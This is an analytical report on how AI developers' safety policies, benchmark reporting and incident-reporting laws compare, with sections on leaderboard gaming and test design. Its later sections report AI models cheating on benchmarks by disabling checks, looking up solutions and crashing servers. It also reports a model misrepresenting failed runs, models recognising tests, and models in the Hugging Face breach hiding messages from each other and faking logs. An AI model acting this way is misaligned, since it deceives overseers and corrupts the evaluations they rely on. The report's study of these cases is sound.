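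He is largely right if Anthropic would never have paused, since the old promise was then also backed only by the embarrassment of breaking it. The old policy's goals at the highest levels were also too remote to guide anyone's work. But the comparison assumes that the runner picks an honest target. A company that sets its own achievable goals and grades itself on them can choose easy ones. In April, Anthropic reported that it had met two Roadmap goals by launching some ambitious security projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Both are worth doing, but starting a project is little evidence that security has improved. Anthropic replaced the first goal with more detailed ones for the projects, which should be a better test.

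The rewrite is closer to honest revision than to gaming. Anthropic announced it before any model had forced a change, published its reasons, and said plainly what it would no longer promise. However, the rewrite relieved the pressure on testers mostly by removing the requirement that caused it, which is also the least burdensome solution for the company.

Williams and Freund also concluded from Anthropic's argument that if one company can't act safely alone, it should campaign harder for rules that bind them all. Anthropic has since gone some way towards this. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for mandatory testing and independent evaluation of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold, at companies with large AI revenue or research budgets. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*,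 such rules would apply directly to Anthropic's own business.

### Clauses about competitors

Anthropic's old policy let the company relax its safeguards in response to what other developers did, so it was not entirely unconditional. Such clauses are common and have become broader.

The 2023 version of Anthropic's scaling policy had a narrow exception. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help stop. The exception in the second version, from October 2024, covered much more ordinary situations. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, since its models would then add little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

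Version 3.0 reversed the starting point. Before, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors had none. Now it begins with weaker ones and promises more in certain situations, which version 3.4 keeps:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has a highly capable model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The promise ends once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
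- **All its competitors are careful.** If there is strong evidence that every developer with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it does.
- **One competitor has a better safeguard.** Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it if it can do so at a similar cost or less, but won't necessarily delay.

The first two promises depend on facts that Anthropic can seldom know, such as what a competitor's unreleased models can do. Anthropic acknowledges this and says it will often have to use its best judgement. The second promise lapses if even one competitor is careless. In a close race with such a competitor, neither promise to delay would apply, which is when a delay would set Anthropic back the most. Anthropic added in April that it remains free to pause in other cases, and by July it was saying that it would "strongly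 consider" doing so.

OpenAI's clause is in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which it had not replaced by August 2026. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are stricter than those in the second version of Anthropic's policy, which did not require Anthropic to keep its safeguards more protective than those of the competitor it was responding to.

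Google DeepMind used looser wording in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic moved close to the same position a year later. Google has since revised its framework, so the February 2025 wording may be out of date.

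Such clauses can lower standards even if everyone uses them in good faith. Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 10. Two developers are at 8, and a third, which has signed no commitments, releases a comparable model at 3. A rule like OpenAI's would let the first two drop to just above 3 if they judged that this added little risk. Each might be right about its own model, but if both dropped, there would be three weakly protected models instead of one.

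On the other hand, if a dangerous model is already available to anyone, strong safeguards on a second one may achieve little and lose the careful developer customers. Safeguards against misuse do lose much of their value in this case, because an attacker can switch to the less protected model. But safeguards against a model that sabotages its own developer remain useful, because a competitor's carelessness does nothing to make that model safer. None of the three companies' clauses distinguishes much between these two dangers.

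### A separate document for the law

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It described the document as its compliance framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements, and said its scaling policy would remain voluntary.

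The table compares the document, as Anthropic summarised it, with version 3.4 of the scaling policy.

| Item | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Meet legal requirements | Set out what Anthropic considers best practice |
| Risks | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI and loss of control | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
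| What counts as a catastrophe | The legal definition, which in California starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident | The most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the collapse of global systems |
| Capability levels | Tiers for each category of risk | Four thresholds, with separate plans for Anthropic and the industry |
| Safeguards | Anthropic's approach to mitigation and to protecting model weights | ASL-3 protections or better; Roadmap goals |
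| Reporting | How Anthropic responds to safety incidents | Public Risk Reports every three to six months |
| Who checks | California's Attorney General | Yearly outside review of procedures; outside review of some Risk Reports |
| Changes | Under SB 53, publication with a justification within 30 days if the change is material | Board approval, with publication by the day the change takes effect |

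The Frontier Compliance Framework, Anthropic's legal document, covers more kinds of risk and much smaller disasters than its voluntary scaling policy. Version 3.0 of the scaling policy dropped radiological and nuclear weapons and all mention of cyber operations, but the framework's summary lists all of these. Anthropic discloses more to the public under the scaling policy. SB 53 requires only confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, while Anthropic's Risk Reports discuss the riskier internal models publicly, with redactions.

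OpenAI divided its promises in a similar way. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The company designed the new Frontier Governance Framework to meet "baseline legal requirements" in California and the EU by applying relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework.

| Item | Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | Preparedness Framework, 2025 |
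|---|---|---|
| Models | Those above the legal compute thresholds, mainly once released | Any with relevant capabilities, whatever their compute |
| Harm | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Risks | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
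| Levels | Tiers 1 to 3 | High and Critical |
| Safeguards | Measures that suit the model and its use | Particular kinds of safeguard for each level |
| If safeguards fall short | No release until the remaining risk is acceptable | No release at High; at Critical, no further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Competitors | No exception in the section on safeguards | May relax safeguards under the conditions above |

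For cyberattacks, the definition of Tier 2 closely follows that of High. But the Preparedness Framework specifies which safeguards a High model needs, including the protection against misalignment in large-scale internal use that OpenAI and its critics argued about in February. The new document's sections on tiers and mitigation specify none for Tier 2. In them, OpenAI promises to adopt measures "as appropriate", so a regulator would find it much harder to show that one was missing.

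Some of the wider coverage is also limited. OpenAI includes harmful manipulation because EU rules require it, but calls its approach exploratory and sets no tiers. It expects to manage most of this risk by monitoring models after release.

METR (2025) published a template that shows what a document written for compliance usually contains. METR wrote it in the voice of an imaginary developer, with sample wording and blank sections to fill in, and based it mainly on the EU's Code of Practice. The template is in the public domain so that anyone can copy it. METR warns that it may not fully comply with the Code and doesn't necessarily reflect METR's idea of a good framework.

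The template begins with how the developer identifies risks, analyses them and decides whether to accept them. OpenAI's document follows the same order, as expected, since both texts follow the Code. A company can describe every step accurately and still leave open how much risk it will accept. A regulator can therefore use such a document to learn how the company reached a decision, but it is less useful for showing that the decision was wrong.

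### Shield or minimum

Keeping its legal commitments in a separate document may let Anthropic set ambitious goals in its scaling policy without risking a penalty. If California could fine the company for missing any of those goals, its lawyers would want to remove the ones it might miss. A less generous reading is that the companies have made sure the state can enforce only what the law already required, and that they can rewrite everything else as they like.

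Anthropic gives a more mundane explanation. The laws define catastrophic risk differently from its scaling policy and cover matters that the policy doesn't, so a single document would be long and confusing. The tables support this explanation, which would account for the separation even if neither company had thought much about liability.

Later events don't fit either of the other readings neatly. Anthropic's most ambitious promise did not last long, even though it was shielded from legal liability. In December 2025, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon their commitments as competition intensified. About two months later, it openly dropped the implied pause from its voluntary policy because of competition. SB 53 had no bearing on this, since Anthropic had designated a different document under the law. But the reasons Anthropic and Karnofsky gave had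 nothing to do with fines, and Karnofsky began pushing for the change months before SB 53 passed, so there is no sign that liability would have ended the promise sooner.

OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework still had some influence on what the company did. In August, OpenAI adopted expensive monitoring for Astra because of the framework's Critical level, though by then it had no legal duty to follow the framework. The Hugging Face incident had, however, given it other reasons to be careful.

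The legal documents also contain substantive commitments. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises not to release a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels, and that framework makes no exception for what competitors do. The EU Code, which Anthropic also signed, lets a developer proceed with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. In that sense, Anthropic must still follow a version of the pause it removed from its own policy. But the developer decides what is acceptable. Under the old scaling policy, outsiders could at least compare a model with a published threshold and the safeguards attached to it.

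The separation therefore limits what California can enforce, whatever the companies intended, most of all where the voluntary document is most specific. The evidence that it protects ambitious goals is much weaker, since Anthropic's goals became less demanding and OpenAI's framework has yet to change. The law still partly covers the voluntary documents, because SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them. Anthropic can miss a Roadmap goal without breaking that rule, but it could break it by publishing a Risk Report that understates a danger it knows about.

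## Leaderboards and test results that cannot be compared

Buyers and journalists compare developers' scores on public tests, so a high score is worth money even though no law requires one. Tests of dangerous ability create the opposite incentive, since a low score can avoid a delay to the model's release. Both kinds of score depend partly on choices that developers often make themselves, such as which version of the model to test and how many attempts to give it.

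### The two versions of Llama 4

Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena) is a website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The organisers convert these votes into a score for each model. A model that scores 100 points higher than another should win about 64% of the votes between them, and one that scores 10 points higher should win about 51%.

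Meta released its Llama 4 models in early April 2025, and one of them, Maverick, took second place on the ranking. According to The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, researchers then noticed in Meta's fine print that the ranked model was an "experimental chat version" that Meta had "optimized for conversationality". The version that anyone could download was different, and The Decoder (2025) reported that it came 32nd when the organisers tested it.

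The organisers also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than usual, with frequent emoticons. The Decoder said this suggested that Meta had tuned the model for the ranking.

The fall of 30 places probably exaggerates the difference in quality. Scores on the ranking were often very close, and an older model, Qwen 2.5, ranked above Anthropic's widely used Sonnet 3.7. But the episode showed how much a change of style could affect a model's rank.

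Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and had optimised this one for chat. The rules did not forbid customised versions, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name. However, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* found no notice that the results didn't apply to the free model. The organisers said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please voters, and promised to change their rules (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

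Meta gamed the leaderboard without breaking its written rules. A buyer who looked up Maverick's rank saw the rank of a different model that wasn't on offer. Meta disclosed the difference in the fine print, which weakens any charge that it meant to hide it. But the tuning was deliberate, since Meta itself described what it was for.

### Private testing before release

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on the ranking in the run-up to Llama 4. The researchers combined records of about 2 million contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find the private entries, they also collected about 5,800 contests from the site in early 2025 and worked out which companies had made the unnamed models.

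Google had 10 private versions in that period and the start-up Reka had one. Singh and colleagues found none from academic labs. Meta's total was 43, including versions on a separate ranking for models that interpret images. A developer could see how each version scored, release the one it preferred and leave the other scores unpublished.

They then tried private testing themselves by entering two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

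Private testing also gives a developer more data, because the developer sees the requests that visitors type. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the ranking's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received less than a third. They also trained versions of a model on mixtures containing different amounts of data from the ranking. As that share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little.

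Several members of the team worked at Cohere, a developer with its own models on the ranking, and they began the study after noticing that the site showed one of those models less often than its rivals. They disclosed this. More importantly, they could not see the final scores of Meta's private versions, so their count shows that Meta had 27 versions to choose from, but not that it released the one with the highest score.

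### Why the best of several scores is too high

Even if all the versions are equally good, choosing the highest score produces an inflated result. Suppose a developer tests *n* versions with the same true score μ, and the limited number of votes adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The expected highest score is:

*E[highest] = μ + c_n σ*, where *c_n = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx*

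Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at *x*, and Φ is the share of the area under the curve to the left of *x*. In the formula, one of the *n* results lands at *x* and the other *n* − 1 fall below it. The value of *c_n* is 0.56 for two versions, 1.16 for five (as in the invented safety test), 2.00 for 27, and 2.25 for 50.

The margins of error in the experiment with identical copies were about ±21 points. If these were 95% intervals, σ was about 11 points. The best of five identical copies would then score about 13 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 22 points too high. Two copies would typically differ by about 12 points, so the observed gap of 17 is unremarkable.

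In practice, versions also differ in quality. If their true scores have a standard deviation of τ, the highest measured score exceeds the average by about *c_n √(τ² + σ²)*. A share τ² / (τ² + σ²) of that lead is real. With 27 versions, σ = 11 and a hypothetical τ of 15, the winner would appear 37 points better than average, of which 24 points would be real. The other 13 would be luck, and new votes after release would remove them.

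### What the organisers dispute

Arena's organisers rejected much of the study in their reply. They objected most strongly to a simulation in which testing 10 versions raised the best score by about 100 points. They said that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily, and that the real gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes and shrank to zero as new votes came in.

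Arena is right about the simulation. By the formula above, a gain of 100 points from 10 versions requires a standard deviation of about 65 points. Elsewhere, Singh and colleagues give a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions, which implies a standard deviation of only about 27. The two figures can't describe the same simulation, and neither measures how much Meta gained. Arena's figure of 11 points fits the formula if the noise falls to about 5 points by the time a model has 3,000 votes.

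Arena also pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was statistical noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the study's point, because a developer can exploit noise by picking the best of several scores.

The two sides also disagree about the gain that remains after the noise is removed. Arena said any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. LMArena similarly welcomed private testing that helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences". That is fair if the votes measure what users need. But Llama 4's experimental version really was better at winning votes, so new votes would not have corrected its rank. The ArenaHard experiment points to the same problem, though Arena noted that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the doubling may not carry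 over to the live ranking.

Singh and colleagues called private testing an undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies. Arena replied that every developer could test privately and that the policy had been public since March 2024. That month, LMSYS (2024), the research group then running the ranking, did announce "preview testing" with commercial and open-source developers. But Arena also promised in its reply that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers could test several versions, which suggests that the earlier policy had not made this clear.

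Arena first responded that it published only the score of the model a company released. This disappointed the software developer Simon Willison, who argued that the rule gives companies a strong incentive to game the ranking, because they can still test dozens of versions and release the one with the highest score.

### The ranking's rules in 2026

Arena's current rules would prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 case. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, allows a developer to have a model ranked before its general release only if the developer confirms in writing that the public will get the identical model. The model must become public within two weeks of the score. If the released version differs, Arena removes it from the ranking until Arena can retest it.

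The rules on private testing have changed less. The table compares them with the study's five main recommendations.

| Recommendation by Singh and colleagues | Arena's rules, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Arena gives the results to the developer privately, and the developer may withdraw an unreleased model |
| Set a public limit on private versions, for example three at a time | Several versions allowed, "subject to our system's constraints" |
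| Retire the same share of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| Show visitors the models with the most uncertain scores | Public models usually appear equally often, with more exposure for new or leading ones |
| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena now marks the score of any privately tested model as preliminary until the model has enough new votes. In 2025 it planned to do so only for developers that tested more than 10 versions at once, and to require 2,000 new votes. The new rule doesn't specify how many votes are enough. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated version of the rules, keeps the same approach to private testing.

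This removes most of the luck from a score if readers wait for the final one. It doesn't stop a developer from trying 27 styles and releasing the one voters like best, and outsiders still can't see how many it tried.

Arena also sells evaluations to AI labs, including companies it ranks, and said in January that OpenAI, Google and xAI use its work (LMArena, 2026). This gives it a reason to keep large developers satisfied, although there is no evidence that it has changed a public score for one of them.

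### Counting attempts on a dangerous task

How a developer counts attempts can also determine whether a model crosses a capability threshold. Suppose the invented developer's test has 100 cyberattack tasks and a threshold of 50. The model always solves 40 of the tasks, never solves another 30, and has a 20% chance of solving each of the remaining 30 on any given attempt.

| When a task counts as solved | Score | Safeguards required? |
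|---|---|---|
| All of five attempts succeed | 40% | No |
| A single attempt succeeds | 46% | No |
| At least one of five attempts succeeds | 60% | Yes |
| At least one of 30 attempts succeeds | 70% | Yes |

Three developers could honestly publish 40%, 46% and 60% for the same model. The right count depends on the purpose of the test. A customer who needs reliable work cares whether every attempt succeeds, but an attacker can often keep trying until one does, so a safety test should normally allow many attempts. A developer that allows only one attempt and finds its model below the threshold needs to explain why an attacker would stop after one.

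Developers use different methods to count success over repeated attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 88.0% on SRE-Bench, a cybersecurity test, in one attempt and 99.2% within four. But on a test of spreadsheet analysis, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). This stricter count is reasonable for office work and lowers the score, so OpenAI doesn't always choose the more flattering method.

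OpenAI had little to gain from hiding the higher SRE-Bench figure, since it had already decided in August that Astra might have Critical cybersecurity capability. It also added a test on newly found vulnerabilities because the model might have seen the answers to older ones. The choice of method matters much more for a model near a capability threshold, because one extra attempt per task could determine whether the developer needs new safeguards.

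Developers' risk thresholds are also hard to compare. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical risks. Anthropic uses its own tiers for cyber risk in its legal framework. A reader therefore can't tell from the ratings alone whether an OpenAI model is more or less dangerous than an Anthropic one.

### Tools, effort, graders and tasks

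Several other choices affect a score, and some of the effects are very large:

| Choice | Example from 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Software around the model | GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test of adapting to unfamiliar environments | 62.7% in the organisers' standard setup, 99.9% with a provider's adapter |
| Attempts | GPT-6 Astra on SRE-Bench | 88.0% in one attempt, 99.2% within four |
| Grader | GPT-5.5 on the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects | An AI judge's score was almost three times too high compared with human graders |
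| Missing tasks | Claude Fable 5 on the same index | 16.1% of the 218 projects graded, at least 14.6% of all 240 |

EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement highlighted the 99.9% score. The foundation that runs the test recorded both scores, so readers can see which one OpenAI chose to highlight. The higher score may well better reflect what customers can do with the right software, but it can't be compared with a rival's score from the standard setup.

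The figures for freelance work come from The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The graders couldn't finish testing Fable 5 because the US government had restricted access to it, so they calculated the worst case and found that the model would still have come first if it had failed all 22 missing projects. This is a good way to report an incomplete test because the missing results can't change the conclusion.

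OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at about 5% of Fable's cost per task. But Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113, because the organisers had excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model was used. Including those nine could have erased Astra's lead only if Fable had scored about 25% or less on the other 113 and full marks on all nine. That is unlikely, so the lead probably doesn't depend on the exclusion.

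The cost comparison is less reliable. OpenAI ran Astra at a setting it calls "xhigh" and compared it with Fable at maximum effort. Higher effort usually costs more, so the settings may explain part of the difference. A buyer would learn more from comparing what each model costs to reach the same score.

### When an index and real work disagree

Tests can also disagree because they cover different abilities. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, on which GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are roughly level at the top. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave both models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. Astra averaged 65% and Fable 82%, a difference of 17 points, and none of the six models tested met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

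By contrast, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% in the previous round, in October, when Epoch AI gave its models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and planning research (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The percentages are shares of the points on a grading sheet, so 65% still means work that a manager would reject or send back. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

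Hong and colleagues list several reasons why benchmark scores overstate how much useful work models can do, including that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and that developers sometimes train models for the test. Such training could explain part of a gap like the one in November. But models that are equally good on average can have different strengths, and Epoch AI's tasks may happen to suit Fable. With so few tasks, all from one organisation, a 17-point gap is weak evidence of how the models compare on other work.

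Another test published that month gave the reverse order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, law and finance, but found it poor at software engineering. OpenAI could truthfully cite this result, and Anthropic could do the same with Epoch AI's. The most useful test for a buyer is the one whose tasks most resemble the work the buyer needs done.

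Evaluators also change their tests for good reasons. Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Removing it keeps the test useful but lowers the average score of any model that could do the task, so scores from before and after aren't comparable.

Many benchmarks have more basic problems. In October, Epoch AI reported that it had verified one of the benchmarks it had newly reviewed and judged three flawed. Four others had published too little information for a verdict (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

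### Models that cheat on tests

A score can be wrong even if the developer made every choice fairly, because the model may exploit a weakness in the test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, searched its records of past tests for such cases in 2025. Hamin and Edelman define cheating as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the test is meant to measure and how the evaluators built it. Under this definition, a model can cheat without breaking an explicit rule or understanding that it is cheating.

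They found two kinds. In *solution contamination*, the model obtains the answer. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, some models searched the internet for published solutions, which accounted for successes in at least 0.3% of the records. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix software bugs, some looked up later versions of the code that contained the fix, which accounted for successes in at least 0.1%.

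In *grader gaming*, a model satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task. In at least 0.2% of the SWE-bench records, models disabled the checks that would have shown their code to be wrong. The highest rate, at least 4.8% of records, was on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench. The task was to exploit a particular weakness in a server, but models got credit by overwhelming the server until it crashed.

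Most of these rates are too low to change a ranking by much, but 4.8% could matter near a threshold. If the invented developer's model scored 52 on the cyberattack test and 4.8 of those points came from crashing servers, removing them would lower its score to 47.2, below the threshold of 50. The developer would have a good argument for removing them, because the test was meant to measure something else. It would have less reason to look for cheating on a commercial benchmark, where removing points gained that way would only lower its rank. A developer that checks both kinds of test equally carefully is harder to accuse of correcting only the scores it wants lowered.

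Other evaluators have found larger effects. NIST reports that when Scale AI, a data and testing company, blocked access to a website that hosted many benchmarks, models' performance fell by about 15%. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built versions of common tests that could be passed only by cheating, and some leading models cheated in most cases. More capable models generally cheated more. This makes comparisons unfair, because a model that does the task as intended can score lower than one that cheats.

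A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi. A good safety test result is then weaker evidence of how the model will behave in use, even if the developer ran the test as promised.

CAISI suggests using AI tools to help check the records of each test for cheating, closing the loopholes, and stating clearly what models may do. Shared rules on internet access and other tools would also make results from different evaluators easier to compare.

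### Reporting how a test was run

Readers can allow for many of these differences if they know about them. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard account of how a test was run, which a developer could publish separately or include in its system card. It would cover six subjects:

- who the evaluators were, including their expertise and background
- what they tested and for what purpose
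- how they tested it and what the scores mean
- what access, time, money and computing power they had
- how the developer chose and paid them
- who reviewed the work and how readers can ask for corrections

The evaluators would also have to justify their choices and state their assumptions and the limits of their findings. Staufer and colleagues drew up the list from 25 earlier papers and interviews with 10 experts.

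They then scored 20 reports on advanced models from 2023 to 2025, giving each topic 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators had tested, the highest of any topic, but only 0.35 on access and resources and 0.15 on how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Scores varied widely even within one company, with four Google DeepMind documents ranging from 0.56 to 1.44 overall.

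The scores measure how much the reports disclose, not how good the tests were, so a careful test with a short report would score badly. The low scores are not evidence of gaming either, because the reports had no common standard to follow, and some evaluators may have left out details to protect confidential information.

An audit card would show honest differences in method, such as one developer allowing a single attempt and another allowing 30. It would be less effective against deliberate selection, because a developer could describe its chosen run in full and omit the runs it discarded, which none of the six subjects specifically covers. Either of two additions would address this: the number of versions and runs tested, with all their scores, or a record of the planned method dated before the first run. Independent evaluators could check both against the computer logs. For Llama 4, a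 card with all the scores would have shown how each of the 27 private versions performed and which, if any, Meta released.

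## Incident and risk reports with different definitions and deadlines

Developers must also send regulators reports that aren't tied to a release. They must report serious incidents, and in California they must regularly summarise the risks of models they use internally. The developer is the first to judge whether an event counts as an incident and when it learned of the event. In regular reports, it may also choose how to calculate the figures.

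### The duties side by side

The American state laws share one definition of a "critical safety incident". It appears in SB 53 from the California Legislature, in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and, according to Arnold and Llerena's article discussed below, in the Illinois law too. It has four parts:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and this causes death or injury.
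- A catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) becomes real and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

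The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) quotes this definition, but it is about high-risk AI systems and does not address the separate duty for general-purpose models. The safety chapter of the Code of Practice is more specific about those models, explicitly including serious cybersecurity breaches and setting a deadline for each kind of incident.

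| Duty | What counts | Who receives the report | Is it public? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, incidents | The four kinds above | Office of Emergency Services | No; anonymised yearly summary from January 2027 | 15 days from discovery |
| New York RAISE Act, incidents (from January 2027) | The same four kinds | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No; anonymised yearly summary from January 2028 | 72 hours from deciding that an incident has occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
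| Illinois SB 315, incidents (from January 2027) | The same four kinds | State emergency agency and Attorney General | No; anonymised yearly summary by January 2029 | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
| All three states, imminent risk of death or serious injury | An incident that poses such a risk | A suitable authority, such as the police | No duty to publish | 24 hours |
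| EU AI Act | Serious incidents with systemic-risk models | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish | "Without undue delay" |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | The same | No duty to publish | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California SB 53, internal risk | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | No | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |

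The Illinois details come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*. Its incident section has no separate start date, so it should apply from 1 January 2027, the effective date BillTrack50 lists for the law. The wording of the AI Act's duty comes from act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

These deadlines start from different events, which matters as much as their length. California's deadline runs from the day the developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a developer that is still investigating can argue that it hasn't yet discovered one. The Illinois deadline runs from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, which removes most of the advantage of delaying a formal conclusion. The Code's deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

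The strictest deadline depends on the incident. For a disruption of critical infrastructure, the Code's two-day deadline is shorter than New York's 72 hours. For a cyberattack that injures nobody and costs far less than $1 billion, the Code's five-day deadline may be the only fixed one, because the state laws may not require a report.

The first reports to the states are short. The developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a brief description. In California and New York, the developer also states whether the incident involved internal use. All frontier developers have to report, but only large ones face a civil penalty for failing to.

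### Quarterly summaries of internal risk

A large developer must regularly send California a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, which are the models outsiders know least about. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a confidential portal for these summaries and for incident reports. Only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law.

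The developer can replace the three-month interval with another "reasonable" schedule by telling the state in writing. New York and Illinois will also require quarterly summaries, but developers there will need the state's agreement to use a different schedule.

The word "any" gives developers the more important discretion, because a developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that a duty of this kind gives companies a reason to skip risk assessments or do them less thoroughly, unless the law sets a minimum standard. SB 53 partly guards against this by requiring a large developer's framework to cover internal risk, but the framework can promise few assessments. The summaries are confidential, so there is no public evidence that any developer has skipped or weakened its assessments.

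Confidentiality also limits what governments can do with the summaries. SB 53 expressly lets California officials pass incident reports to the legislature and the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries. New York's law lets its office share the summaries with other government bodies.

### What the Hugging Face incident could have triggered

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful test of these definitions because it was serious but apparently injured nobody. OpenAI's models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, for which OpenAI had switched off some of their usual safeguards. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs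 weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it with Hugging Face and informed the company on 20 July, and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

Of the three state laws, only California's was in force. Arnold and Llerena found that three of the four kinds of incident it defines didn't apply, because they require death, injury or enormous damage. The fourth applies only if the answer to each of three questions is yes.

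In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it arguable that the models had deceived OpenAI, but nobody outside the company knew then whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. The case for deception is now stronger. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that a later outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that the models had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs.

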